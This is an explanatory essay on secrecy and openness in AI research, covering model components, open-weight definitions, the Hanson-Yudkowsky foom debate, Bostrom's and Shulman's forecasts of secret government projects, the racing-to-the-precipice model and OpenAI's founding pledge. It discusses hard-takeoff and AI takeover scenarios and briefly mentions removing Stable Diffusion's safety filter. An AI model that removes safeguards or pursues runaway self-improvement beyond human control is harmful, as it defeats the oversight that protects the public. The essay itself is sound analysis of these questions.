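# Secrecy and openness in advanced AI research: what was expected in the 2010s and what happened

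## What can be shared or withheld in AI research

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) research means sharing part of the work outside the organisation that did it. That part may be an idea, code, a dataset, a finished model, or knowledge of what the model can do and what harm it might cause. From about 2008, writers on the risks of advanced AI disagreed about whether the most capable systems would come from open research or secret projects. AI researchers and the founders of the laboratory OpenAI later joined the argument. People argued about both what would happen and what should happen. These questions are separate, since someone could expect laboratories to publish everything and wish that they wouldn't.

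Most of the systems at issue today come from machine learning. A developer writes a program with a very large number of adjustable values, then runs data through it while an algorithm changes the values to improve the output. The values at the end of this training are the model's weights. The phrase "open source", borrowed from ordinary software, therefore fits AI badly. Anyone can build a web browser from its published source code, but the source code of a language model only gives them an untrained program.

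### From the idea to the finished model

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) listed the parts of a model and what each allows an outsider to do. They wrote mainly about risk and argued that developers should hold back some future models, but the list is useful even to readers who disagree with that conclusion.

The first thing a laboratory can share or withhold is a research idea, such as a new way of training or a trick that makes a network learn faster. Ideas are very easy to copy, and an outsider who has one can try it in their own system, but they still have to do most of the labour of getting it to work. Part of that labour depends on what Seger and colleagues call tacit knowledge, which only certain engineers inside a laboratory have and which is sometimes necessary for training an advanced model at all.

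A model's architecture specifies what kinds of layers it has, how they connect, and what inputs it takes. Knowing the architecture teaches an outsider how to train a similar model, but they still need data to train it on. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and their competitors built on it.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia, distinguishes the data used to pre-train a language model from the data used to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), teach it preferences, and evaluate it. An outsider who has the data can see what the model learned from. To train on it, they also need the training code, which defines the architecture and adjusts the weights. Publishing the settings, or hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, also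 helps outsiders a great deal, because finding good settings by trial takes a lot of computing.

Computing power, unlike code or data, can't be published. A developer can release all its code and training data, but outsiders still need chips to train the model. In 2023 Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10–100 million, which only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could afford. But the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. They cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and a theoretical price of $450,000 for an equally powerful model by September 2022.

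A model's weights are a file of numbers, usually under 256 gigabytes when Seger and colleagues wrote. Outsiders who have the weights can use the model if they also have its architecture, suitable hardware and a program to run it, which other developers can easily write. They can also fine-tune it for very little compared with the cost of training. The original developer loses control of the model because it cannot recall a file that strangers have copied. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code. However, having the weights does not give outsiders the means to produce them again.

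A developer can also let people use a model while keeping the weights private, usually through an application programming interface (API). The user sends a request over the network, and the developer's machines run the model and return the answer, on terms that the developer sets and can revoke. The developer can enforce rules on users and inspect the data a customer wants to use for fine-tuning. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through the developer's service or not at all. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable, and fully open. Even a generous level of access may not help people much in practice. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, since people also need the resources and skill to use what they receive. Conversely, an easy interface can make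 a closed model usable by malicious people who know little about computers.

The last kind of information is test results, which show outsiders what has become possible but give them nothing to run. That knowledge can be very useful to a competitor. Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, studied nine GPT-3-type models and concluded that the publicity around GPT-3's abilities had sped up the development of the others.

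### The paper without the computers, the weights without the recipe

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, gave readers the main ideas and a description of the model. A good programmer who read it would still have needed several million dollars of computing to use those ideas at that scale.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had the necessary computers and produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, according to Cottier's study for the research group Rethink Priorities. Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was the first deliberate replication of GPT-3 that was equally good and that Cottier counts as open-source. It took 23 months, so our programmer had to wait nearly two years for a large company to pay for the work. The wait doesn't reflect difficulty alone, because an organisation with the computers also had to be willing to give the model away.

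In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model for step-by-step reasoning, with weights that anyone can download. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek also released several distilled versions (models trained on R1's outputs) and outlined its training method, but withheld the full recipe and the datasets. A programmer with the necessary hardware can therefore run R1, adapt it and build a product on it, but cannot check what it learned from or retrain it from the beginning with something changed. *Open R1*, a project of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts many of the models that developers share, quickly set out to build the missing pieces so that anyone could reproduce the whole process.

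A model's weights are more useful than the paper about it to someone who wants to put the model to work. The paper is probably more useful for building the next model, at least for a rival who already has the chips, because a full account of the training reveals much more about method than the weights do. A developer who wants to stay ahead of other laboratories therefore has reason to withhold the details of training, while one who wants to keep a dangerous tool from the public has reason to withhold the weights.

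### Open weights and open source

R1 is an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer has published the data and the training code. People often call such models "open source", but open-source AI is a stricter standard, and its exact definition is in dispute.

The most influential definition of open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, released in 2024, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

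The developer does not have to supply all the data itself, and people disagree about whether it should. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe both sides in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. Some people hold that training data serves as the source code of an AI system, because the weights encode statistical properties of the data. Others answer that privacy, licences and consent often rule out full release. The Open Source Initiative argues that its compromise enables full reproducibility without requiring it, and warns that a stricter rule would leave open-source AI a tiny niche.

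Many well-known "open" models meet neither standard. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source, but Seger and colleagues note that the licence barred commercial use by companies with over 700 million monthly users and forbade training other language models on its outputs. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one contributor argued that R1 also falls short because it was released without information about its training data or the code for processing the data and training the model. Smith and colleagues class both models as open-weight. They reserve the term "fully open source" for the few releases that provide everything, including training data, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

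The label "open" changes what outsiders think they can check. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the label tends to overstate how transparent a release is, since nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data. It also treats the weights as the most important component for controlling risk, because a person needs them to adapt a model to a new purpose.

### Openness by degrees

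Researchers saw this difficulty well before large language models made it pressing. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". These dimensions include science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, and an organisation's goals and plans. A laboratory can be more open about some of these than others. Bostrom thought the right policy might also differ between them, partly because openness about science and code could tighten a race between developers, while openness about safety techniques seemed plainly good.

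Openness is a matter of degree. Bostrom remarked that even the most open large AI project of his day could have been much more open, by putting always-on webcams and microphones in the laboratory so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings. Nobody did this or seriously proposed it. When people in the 2010s called AI research open, they mainly meant that researchers published their ideas and a fair amount of their code.

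### What researchers published, about 2012–2017

This narrower openness was real, and remarkable by the standards of most industries. Bostrom observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at technical conferences and posted it on preprint servers, as academics did. Sometimes they also released the source code, which made the work easier to replicate. Staff and interns moved between organisations and carried ideas with them. All four companies had also released machine learning platforms under open-source licences. The best known is Google's TensorFlow, released in November 2015. It gave outsiders tools for building and training models, but not the data or computing power Google used to train its own.

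Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that by 2018, AI researchers routinely posted their papers first on arXiv, a free online preprint repository that doesn't make them wait for peer review. A new method could therefore reach every competitor as soon as researchers had written it up.

Bostrom noted that many other companies were more secretive, particularly those whose AI work was closer to products. He did not name them, but Apple was the usual example until December 2016, when it announced that its AI researchers could publish.

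Researchers showed how strongly they felt about the norm in the spring of 2018, when the publisher Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge readers. The editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* had resigned en masse in 2001 to found a free one, and by 2018 virtually all the field's main outlets charged neither readers nor authors. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a former executive editor of *Machine Learning*, posted a pledge not to submit to, review for or edit the new journal. Retraction Watch (2018) counted more than 2,000 signatures at the start of May. By 15 May there were about 3,000, mostly from academic computer scientists, according to a *Science* article excerpted by the librarian Gary Price (2018) in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?*

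The pledge drew three thousand signatures in a few weeks over a single journal that had not yet published an issue, which is good evidence of a strong norm, but only about papers. The signatories objected to charging people to read or publish research. Nobody was proposing to keep the research secret, and the pledge did not cover data or weights. Most signatories were academics, so the pledge is weaker evidence of what companies would do once publishing went against their interests.

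### Why firms let their staff publish

Companies had their own reasons for openness. In Bostrom's largely economic account, recruitment is perhaps the strongest. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish and speak at conferences, because that is how they build a reputation with their peers and future employers. This preference is probably strongest among the most talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A firm that wanted to hire them had to let them publish, whether or not its managers cared about the progress of science.

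Publishing results also brought the firm prestige and let managers measure in-house research against an outside standard, which is hard when nobody outside has seen the work.

Companies also needed to keep up with research done elsewhere. Economists call the ability to understand and use others' discoveries "absorptive capacity", and a firm acquires it partly by doing original research itself. This explains why a company might pay for research that its competitors can read. Copying an idea also takes time and effort, so a company that publishes one often still has an effective monopoly on it for a while, even without a patent or secrecy.

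Finally, a firm can profit from an idea it has given away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Other mines may copy the method, but the company can still use it to dig its own ore. Similarly, a software firm may give a program away and sell the support. The same reasoning applied to a company with an enormous stock of data, its own data centres and a product used by a billion people, which could benefit from almost any improvement in machine learning even if others had it too. Smith and colleagues observe that free software platforms such as PyTorch, which came out of Facebook, also let their owners shape the default methods and workflows of the whole field.

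None of these reasons depends on a belief in openness for its own sake, and they apply much more strongly to some components than to others. Researchers build their reputations on papers, and a company gains when everybody learns to use its tool, but neither motive gives the company much reason to share its data or the trained model behind a profitable product. Even publishing papers made sense only while the ideas in them were worth less to competitors than the talent and goodwill the company gained.

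## What early writers on AI risk expected, 2008–2014

The economic case for publishing assumes that competitors can use what they read. In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with advanced AI, thought the most important advances might not work outside the project that made them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected them to spread much as other technologies had. The two argued in a long series of blog posts and again in person in 2011. The institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

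"Foom" was Eliezer Yudkowsky's word for a hard takeoff, in which an AI rises from modest ability to far above human ability within weeks or even hours. He and Robin Hanson mainly debated how likely this was, and whether laboratories would publish papers was a side issue. But a takeoff would leave everyone else behind only if the gains stayed within one project, so both men had to forecast how much one project's work would help another.

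### Would one project's advances help another?

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which builds tools that help it build better tools. It sells a few minor patents and keeps its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would speed up the building of computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having become radically more productive. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed a key idea. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large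 community of builders and users. If he was right, a company that works in secret loses access to most of the insights it needs.

Yudkowsky expected the opposite. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 assessment by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, collects the main passages. The systems that researchers presented at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can) differed so much in design that Yudkowsky found it very hard to imagine one passing on what it had learned to another. He thought even two AIs with the same design would have trouble, because if each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concepts about it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He also argued that an AI could rewrite its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system with different code, so it would use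 its own gains to make further ones.

He also expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's if somebody knew how to write it. A small group with the right insights could then pull ahead using equipment that nobody would notice, a scenario the debaters called a brain in a box in a basement. He allowed that a large agency with enormous amounts of hardware might get there first.

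Yudkowsky expected advances to stay with the projects that made them because they would be incompatible with other projects' work. His forecast did not depend on anyone hiding them. He came closer to predicting concealment in a comment on one of Hanson's posts, where he wrote that competitors share less when their values differ and when each hopes to be first to some Holy Grail. He therefore thought Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values were to cooperate. He argued separately, in a 2017 document, that a project should be able to keep its research within a trusted group. The Singularity Institute was a real example of the small group in his forecast. It hoped to build a self-improving AI itself and had sought money for this on its website in 2006.

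Hanson attributed the variety of AI designs to the field's youth. He wrote that new technologies begin in "a dizzying variety of styles" and then settle on one that later looks obvious. Few people remember abandoned alternatives such as steam-powered cars or mail by pneumatic tube. He expected AI designs to converge in the same way, making it easier for projects to exchange learned content and improvements. He thought growth might still be very fast, but that AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together.

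Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead of the rest. Leaked information lets others copy the leader, and shared standards make copying easier. He thought this was why farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs in the history of life. He advised people who feared that one competitor would dominate the next great innovation to promote whatever narrows the gap. Since leaks and shared standards both do so, this was in effect a safety argument for openness.

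### Scoring the debate in 2023

1a3orn picked out the claims that events had since tested and asked, for each, whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised. Yudkowsky won on Cyc, a vast database of hand-entered facts that Hanson had admired and expected serious AI projects to import, and, by a smaller margin, on whether AI would arrive before computer emulations of scanned human brains. Hanson won on sharing learned content, sharing improvements, and the importance of computing power. Overall, 1a3orn judged that Hanson had done a little better, though other weightings could make it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

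The evidence on sharing was that almost everyone had adopted neural networks, and largely a single design, the transformer. A better transformer helps with speech, text and images. Developers routinely reuse what one network has learned for a new task, and they can combine two fine-tuned versions of an image generator by averaging their weights.

Several people who replied thought Yudkowsky was right on this point. One observed that developers mostly train new systems from scratch. Another said there was no real way to transfer knowledge between two language models except by training one on the other's outputs. Someone else cited papers in which researchers had averaged the weights of language models, but the method required models that had the same initial weights and shared their early training. Most large models don't meet that condition.

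The best objection was that Yudkowsky, in writing about an AI's source code, was describing an AI that improves its own way of thinking, and in a modern system much of that way of thinking lies in the weights. An adjustment to one network's weights is nearly useless to a separately trained network. 1a3orn's examples of better transformers don't answer this objection, because they are improvements that human researchers make to a general design. Hanson seems to have been right about ideas and code, which move easily between projects, but Yudkowsky's forecast seems to hold up much better for what a particular model has learned.

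Hanson seems to have won more clearly on computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because its developers wrote their program for graphics chips, which let them train a much bigger network. In the discussion, 1a3orn compared estimates that algorithms became about 44 times more efficient from 2012 to 2020, while the computing used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold.

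One commenter objected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a copy of the transformer paper than from a shipment of modern chips, because they wouldn't have known what to do with the chips. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a good language model once somebody has trained it. 1a3orn replied that the models that fit on a laptop were much worse than the leading ones, and that Yudkowsky had claimed a 2008 desktop could hold a human-level mind that was able to learn. The first commenter was right that hardware alone achieves nothing, but that doesn't vindicate the forecast that a project could succeed without large amounts of it.

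The secrecy of later years is some evidence for Hanson's view that AI projects can easily use one another's advances, because a laboratory has no competitive reason to hide a method that its rivals couldn't use. 1a3orn remarked that AI work builds so easily on other work that many people worried about AI want all research done in secret. That worry makes sense only if Hanson was right about how easily advances spread.

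They also give evidence against Hanson's view of the developers. He expected AI companies to behave like commercial software developers, whose work he thought "tries much harder to match standards and share sources" than visionaries do. If AI companies choose not to share, advances can stay inside one company, as Yudkowsky predicted, though he barely mentioned this reason. The longer companies can keep a method from leaking, the less accurate Hanson's prediction of widespread growth would be.

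### Governments and secret projects

States have their own reasons to conceal research. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) suggested that a state could start an "AI Manhattan Project" in the hope of having advanced AI to itself for a while, perhaps only some months, and using it to speed up all its other research. A rival that got advanced AI only a few months later might by then be many generations behind in technology. Governments that understood this would have strong incentives to push research forward and to control any system that could set off this acceleration.

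Shulman and Armstrong thought an international agreement on AI could bring great benefits but would be hard to verify. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not the rare materials and large specialised equipment that nuclear weapons require, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every country that signed. A state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish. Their forecast depended on states taking AI's potential seriously, and they favoured controlled development with shared benefits.

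Bostrom took up the same questions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), mostly in its fifth chapter. He thought the winning project might be a very large research programme or a small group, and he did not rule out a lone hacker. A system with many parts to tune would probably need a big team, but a small team might be enough if success depended on a few basic principles. He also thought a small project was more likely to make the final breakthrough if the field had already published most of its progress or released it as open-source software. By this reasoning, years of open research could bring a secret project close to success.

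Bostrom's forecast about governments was firmer. They "would likely seek to nationalize" any project on their territory that they thought close to a takeoff, and a powerful state might try to steal or destroy a foreign one. *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes at length a passage in which Bostrom observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. He expected this to change once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be near. Agencies would then probably start monitoring researchers, and governments might restrict or outlaw civilian work. Bostrom predicted these actions in the passage but did not recommend them there.

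He thought agencies could follow the leading project fairly easily by watching the few projects with the most resources. Finding every project would be much harder because, he wrote, AI research "requires only a personal computer". Still, most capable researchers would have left a trail of papers, conference talks, degrees and forum posts. A team that planned for secrecy from the start could hide behind an ordinary software business, and an investigator would have to analyse its code carefully to find out what it was building. The growth in computing since 2012 has made such concealment much less plausible for a leading project, though a well-known company can still keep its methods secret.

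Carrigan calls the forecast politically naive, chiefly because it assumes that technology firms are not already part of the national security system. That is a reasonable criticism of Bostrom's picture, in which the state has no role in the laboratory until it takes over. But after the quoted passage, Bostrom listed several reasons why governments might miss the danger altogether. Breakthroughs in AI are hard to foresee, officials might dismiss the subject as hype, and industry might lobby against anything that cast doubt on a profitable business. He concluded that a total intelligence failure could not be ruled out.

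The Manhattan Project was evidence for both possibilities. The American military controlled it, and it employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. The United States hid it from the Soviet Union, its wartime ally, while working with Britain and Canada. It was also very hard to start. The physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt remained sceptical even when the project had reached full scale.

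Bostrom also estimated how long a leader could stay ahead by looking at six military and space technologies, including the fission bomb and the first human spaceflight. The second superpower matched the first after between about one month and 60 months, often with help from spies and public information. The delays before other laboratories matched GPT-3 fall within the same range.

He thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison, since they don't need new physical infrastructure. Mathematicians often publish such work, but tend to publish it later when it has strategic value. In 1976 and 1978, academics discovered two of the main ideas in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange encrypted messages. British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s. This is a closer precedent for an AI laboratory that stops publishing than anything about the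 Manhattan Project.

A lead of a few months might be enough. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival's AI was driving most of its own improvement. The leading project might also leak less as it advanced, because an AI doing the work has no disgruntled colleagues for competitors to hire or bribe.

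Some close readers of the book did not accept this. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide for an online reading group, included a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. He thought it conceivable but unlikely that a team with a billion-dollar budget would achieve the roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity it would need to outcompete the rest of the world. Grace expected that circumstances would make either selling or hoarding the obvious choice, and wrote that the inventor of writing would probably have been wrong to hoard it.

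Christiano's point matters for secrecy because a company can sell a technology without explaining it. For example, it can let customers use a model widely through an API while keeping the weights and methods secret. The book's choice between a hidden project and diffusion leaves little room for this arrangement. Bostrom discussed whether developers should be open mainly in a later paper.

### A race in which knowledge adds danger

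Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) to examine what happens when competitors know how far along the others are. The paper appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

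A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, a less capable team can rarely catch up by cutting precautions.

The model assumes that teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two teams compete, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and their capabilities turn out to be 1.2 and 0.8.

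In the first condition, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real state of AI research, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), with a maximum of 1. Here µ/(*en*) is 2/2, or 1, so both teams take every precaution and the stronger one wins safely.

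In the second condition, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, which is half its capability in this example. A weak team knows it will probably lose if it is careful, so it takes risks. The stronger team chooses 0.6 and the weaker 0.4. The stronger team still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 40%.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, only the capability gap between the top two teams matters. The leader's safety level is that gap divided by *e*, up to 1. The weaker team gets nothing from its rival's success, so it is willing to drop all its precautions, which would give it a score of 0.8. The stronger team has to lower its own safety to 0.4 to match that score, which raises the chance of disaster to 60%.

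| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (1.2 against 0.8) | Chance of disaster in this race | Average over all possible capabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own only | 0.6 | 40% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes close races more dangerous, because the leader learns that it can't be cautious and still win, but it can make a race with a wide gap safer. If two teams' capabilities were 1.8 and 0.6, a leader who knew only its own would accept a 10% chance of disaster, while one who knew both would take no risk. With lower enmity and a smaller µ, knowing everyone's capabilities can even be safer on average than knowing only one's own. If both *e* and µ are 0.5, the average chance of disaster for two teams is 78% when they know only their own capabilities and 67% when they know everyone's.

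This result is not a case for secrecy, because the model is safest when teams don't know even their own strength, and a secretive laboratory still knows its own results. Secrecy between rivals corresponds to the second condition, which is safer than full knowledge in some races and more dangerous in others. The model also covers only information about capabilities. Teams in it don't learn techniques from each other or copy each other's code, so we can infer little from it about the effects of publishing research.

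The model also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, and that teams can't make agreements or check one another's precautions, and these assumptions matter just as much. If safety work also made systems more useful, or if the second team could still make a good profit, teams would have less reason to cut corners. The number of teams matters too. With five teams instead of two, and *e* and µ still at 1 and 2, the average chance of disaster rises from zero to 60% even when no team has any information.

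Armstrong and colleagues tentatively suggested encouraging teams to share information when capability mattered little and enmity was low, and to keep it secret when capability mattered more or enmity was higher. They doubted that outsiders could have much influence over this, and warned that secrecy could undermine the trust that agreements need. They more confidently recommended reducing enmity, for instance through joint projects or by sharing technologies and discoveries.

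### Proposals to build AGI in the open

Some people working on AGI were already recommending openness. In *Open Source AI* (2008), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that an open-source design would discourage corruption, let many people search for errors, and encourage political cooperation. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt made a related argument in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), drawing on their work on OpenCog, a project to build AGI with public source code. They doubted that any method could guarantee a friendly AI, but thought developers could improve the odds. They suggested teaching a system ethics in stages, keeping people closely involved in the early part of its self-improvement, and bringing together people with different views, among other measures. They also recommended developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

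These were arguments about how people should build AGI, not predictions that the leading project would be open. They mainly concerned designs and source code. Hibbard's hope that many people would find the errors fits ordinary software better than a language model, whose behaviour comes mostly from its training.

His argument about political cooperation is stronger, and the race model gives a rough idea of how much cooperation could reduce the risk. With two teams and µ = 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average chance of disaster under full knowledge from 42% to 23%, which is also below the 33% for hostile teams that keep their capabilities private. If openness made rivals that much friendlier, the drop in enmity could more than offset the danger of letting them see how close the race was. The model can't show whether openness would have this effect, because enmity is an input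 that the user chooses.

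## OpenAI's promise of openness and its critics, 2015–2017

On 11 December 2015, a group of researchers and technology investors announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that aimed to build AGI in the open. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a deep learning researcher from Google, became research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. Donors committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

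In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The statement did not require publication or mention training data or trained models. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do enormous damage if built or used incorrectly, but they did not say what they would do with a result that looked dangerous.

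Altman went much further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". He said anything the group developed would be available to everyone, although people who adapted it wouldn't have to share their versions. He made no exception for dangerous work. For everyone to be able to use a system, OpenAI would also have to release the trained model or provide access to it.

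It is unclear whether the launch statement included the word "safely". The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the founders as wanting AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's website now ends "as possible", and Alexander quoted it that way within a week of the launch. Including "safely" would have given the founders a public reason to withhold something.

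The founders' correspondence, made public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, shows how they drafted the statement. In a draft of 8 December, Musk wrote that the company's underlying philosophy was to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible". Altman kept the idea in his revision, but the published text mentioned only distributing AI broadly and evenly, which a company can do without giving away the technology. Musk also told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent.

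### Many AIs to check one bad actor

Levy asked the founders whether they would empower "Dr. Evil" if he used their work. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together restrain the bad ones. He thought many AIs would restrain an occasional bad actor in the same way.

The argument starts from a premise that Altman had put to Musk in May 2015, that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. A laboratory could still influence who has it. If one company owns an AI far more powerful than any other, everyone else has to trust that the company means well and has made no serious mistake, and nothing is strong enough to respond if that trust is misplaced. If millions of people have AIs of similar strength, a criminal with one has to contend with all the others.

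This argument for openness doesn't require anyone to trust OpenAI. A laboratory that keeps a powerful AI to itself for safety's sake has to convince others that it will behave well, perhaps for decades. The founders had Google's DeepMind in mind. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first, and in February 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

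In March 2016, Brockman stated the essential condition that the many agents must have "about the same capabilities". Publishing code isn't enough to ensure this, because someone who runs it on a laptop can do far less with it than someone who runs it in a data centre.

### Alexander's objection

Alexander thought the founders were wrong to worry about malicious developers rather than reckless ones. If anyone, even Dr. Evil, could control the first superintelligence, he would consider that a better outcome than people had any right to expect. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair because the best researchers would recognise the danger and join Dr. Good.

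Publication removes that advantage. Once Dr. Good publishes his designs online, Dr. Amoral can run them on a supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing. The least careful person with enough hardware then sets the pace for everyone. Alexander compared OpenAI's plan to stopping one nation from monopolising atomic bombs by sending every household instructions for making one from car parts. In his comparison, a slight mistake in assembly would destroy a hemisphere.

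His objection depends on a hard takeoff and on AI being difficult to control. He allowed that if AI improves slowly, the world will probably have many AIs of similar ability, people can correct problems as they appear, and OpenAI's approach makes most sense. His main reason for fearing a sudden jump came from evolution. By his rough reckoning, it took twenty million years to go from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach humans with nuclear weapons. He suspected that the difficult engineering might be finished at about the level of a cow, after which researchers would need little more than extra simulated neurons. A developer would then have very little time to prepare a harmless system for becoming superhuman, and would lose that time by publishing its work.

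Alexander also asked what harm openness was supposed to prevent. If one company dominated AI as Microsoft had dominated desktop software, he argued, competitors might overtake it or the government might break it up. A government would also notice a company that was becoming a quarter as powerful as itself. A company could therefore seize power only if its AI improved too quickly for anyone to respond, but giving the research to everybody would be most dangerous in that scenario, known as a hard takeoff.

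This reasoning depends on governments being willing and able to restrain a company that grows powerful gradually. A company could gain much influence over ten years without creating an obvious emergency, and a government might prefer using the AI to restraining the company. Alexander's story also leaves out the cost of training. Dr. Amoral has to train the system himself, which gives Dr. Good some time, unless Dr. Good has also published the weights.

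Alexander's essay, which he reconsidered in 2026, was mainly about what OpenAI should do. He did not predict that OpenAI would publish everything, and he hoped its leaders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

### Hibbard's defence of transparency

Bill Hibbard, who had recommended open-source AI in 2008, answered Alexander in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He argued that a fast takeoff was unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions had. Competition would already have forced the winner to use those resources fairly efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden improvement. He also argued that an AI needs time to gather knowledge, because doing so requires interacting with the world.

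He also concluded that open code might help Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral, but that a project with that much hardware and that much contact with the outside world would be hard to hide. He thought governments could find and stop it if the public demanded transparency strongly enough. This would require a degree of public agreement and government competence that Hibbard hoped to create but could not show already existed.

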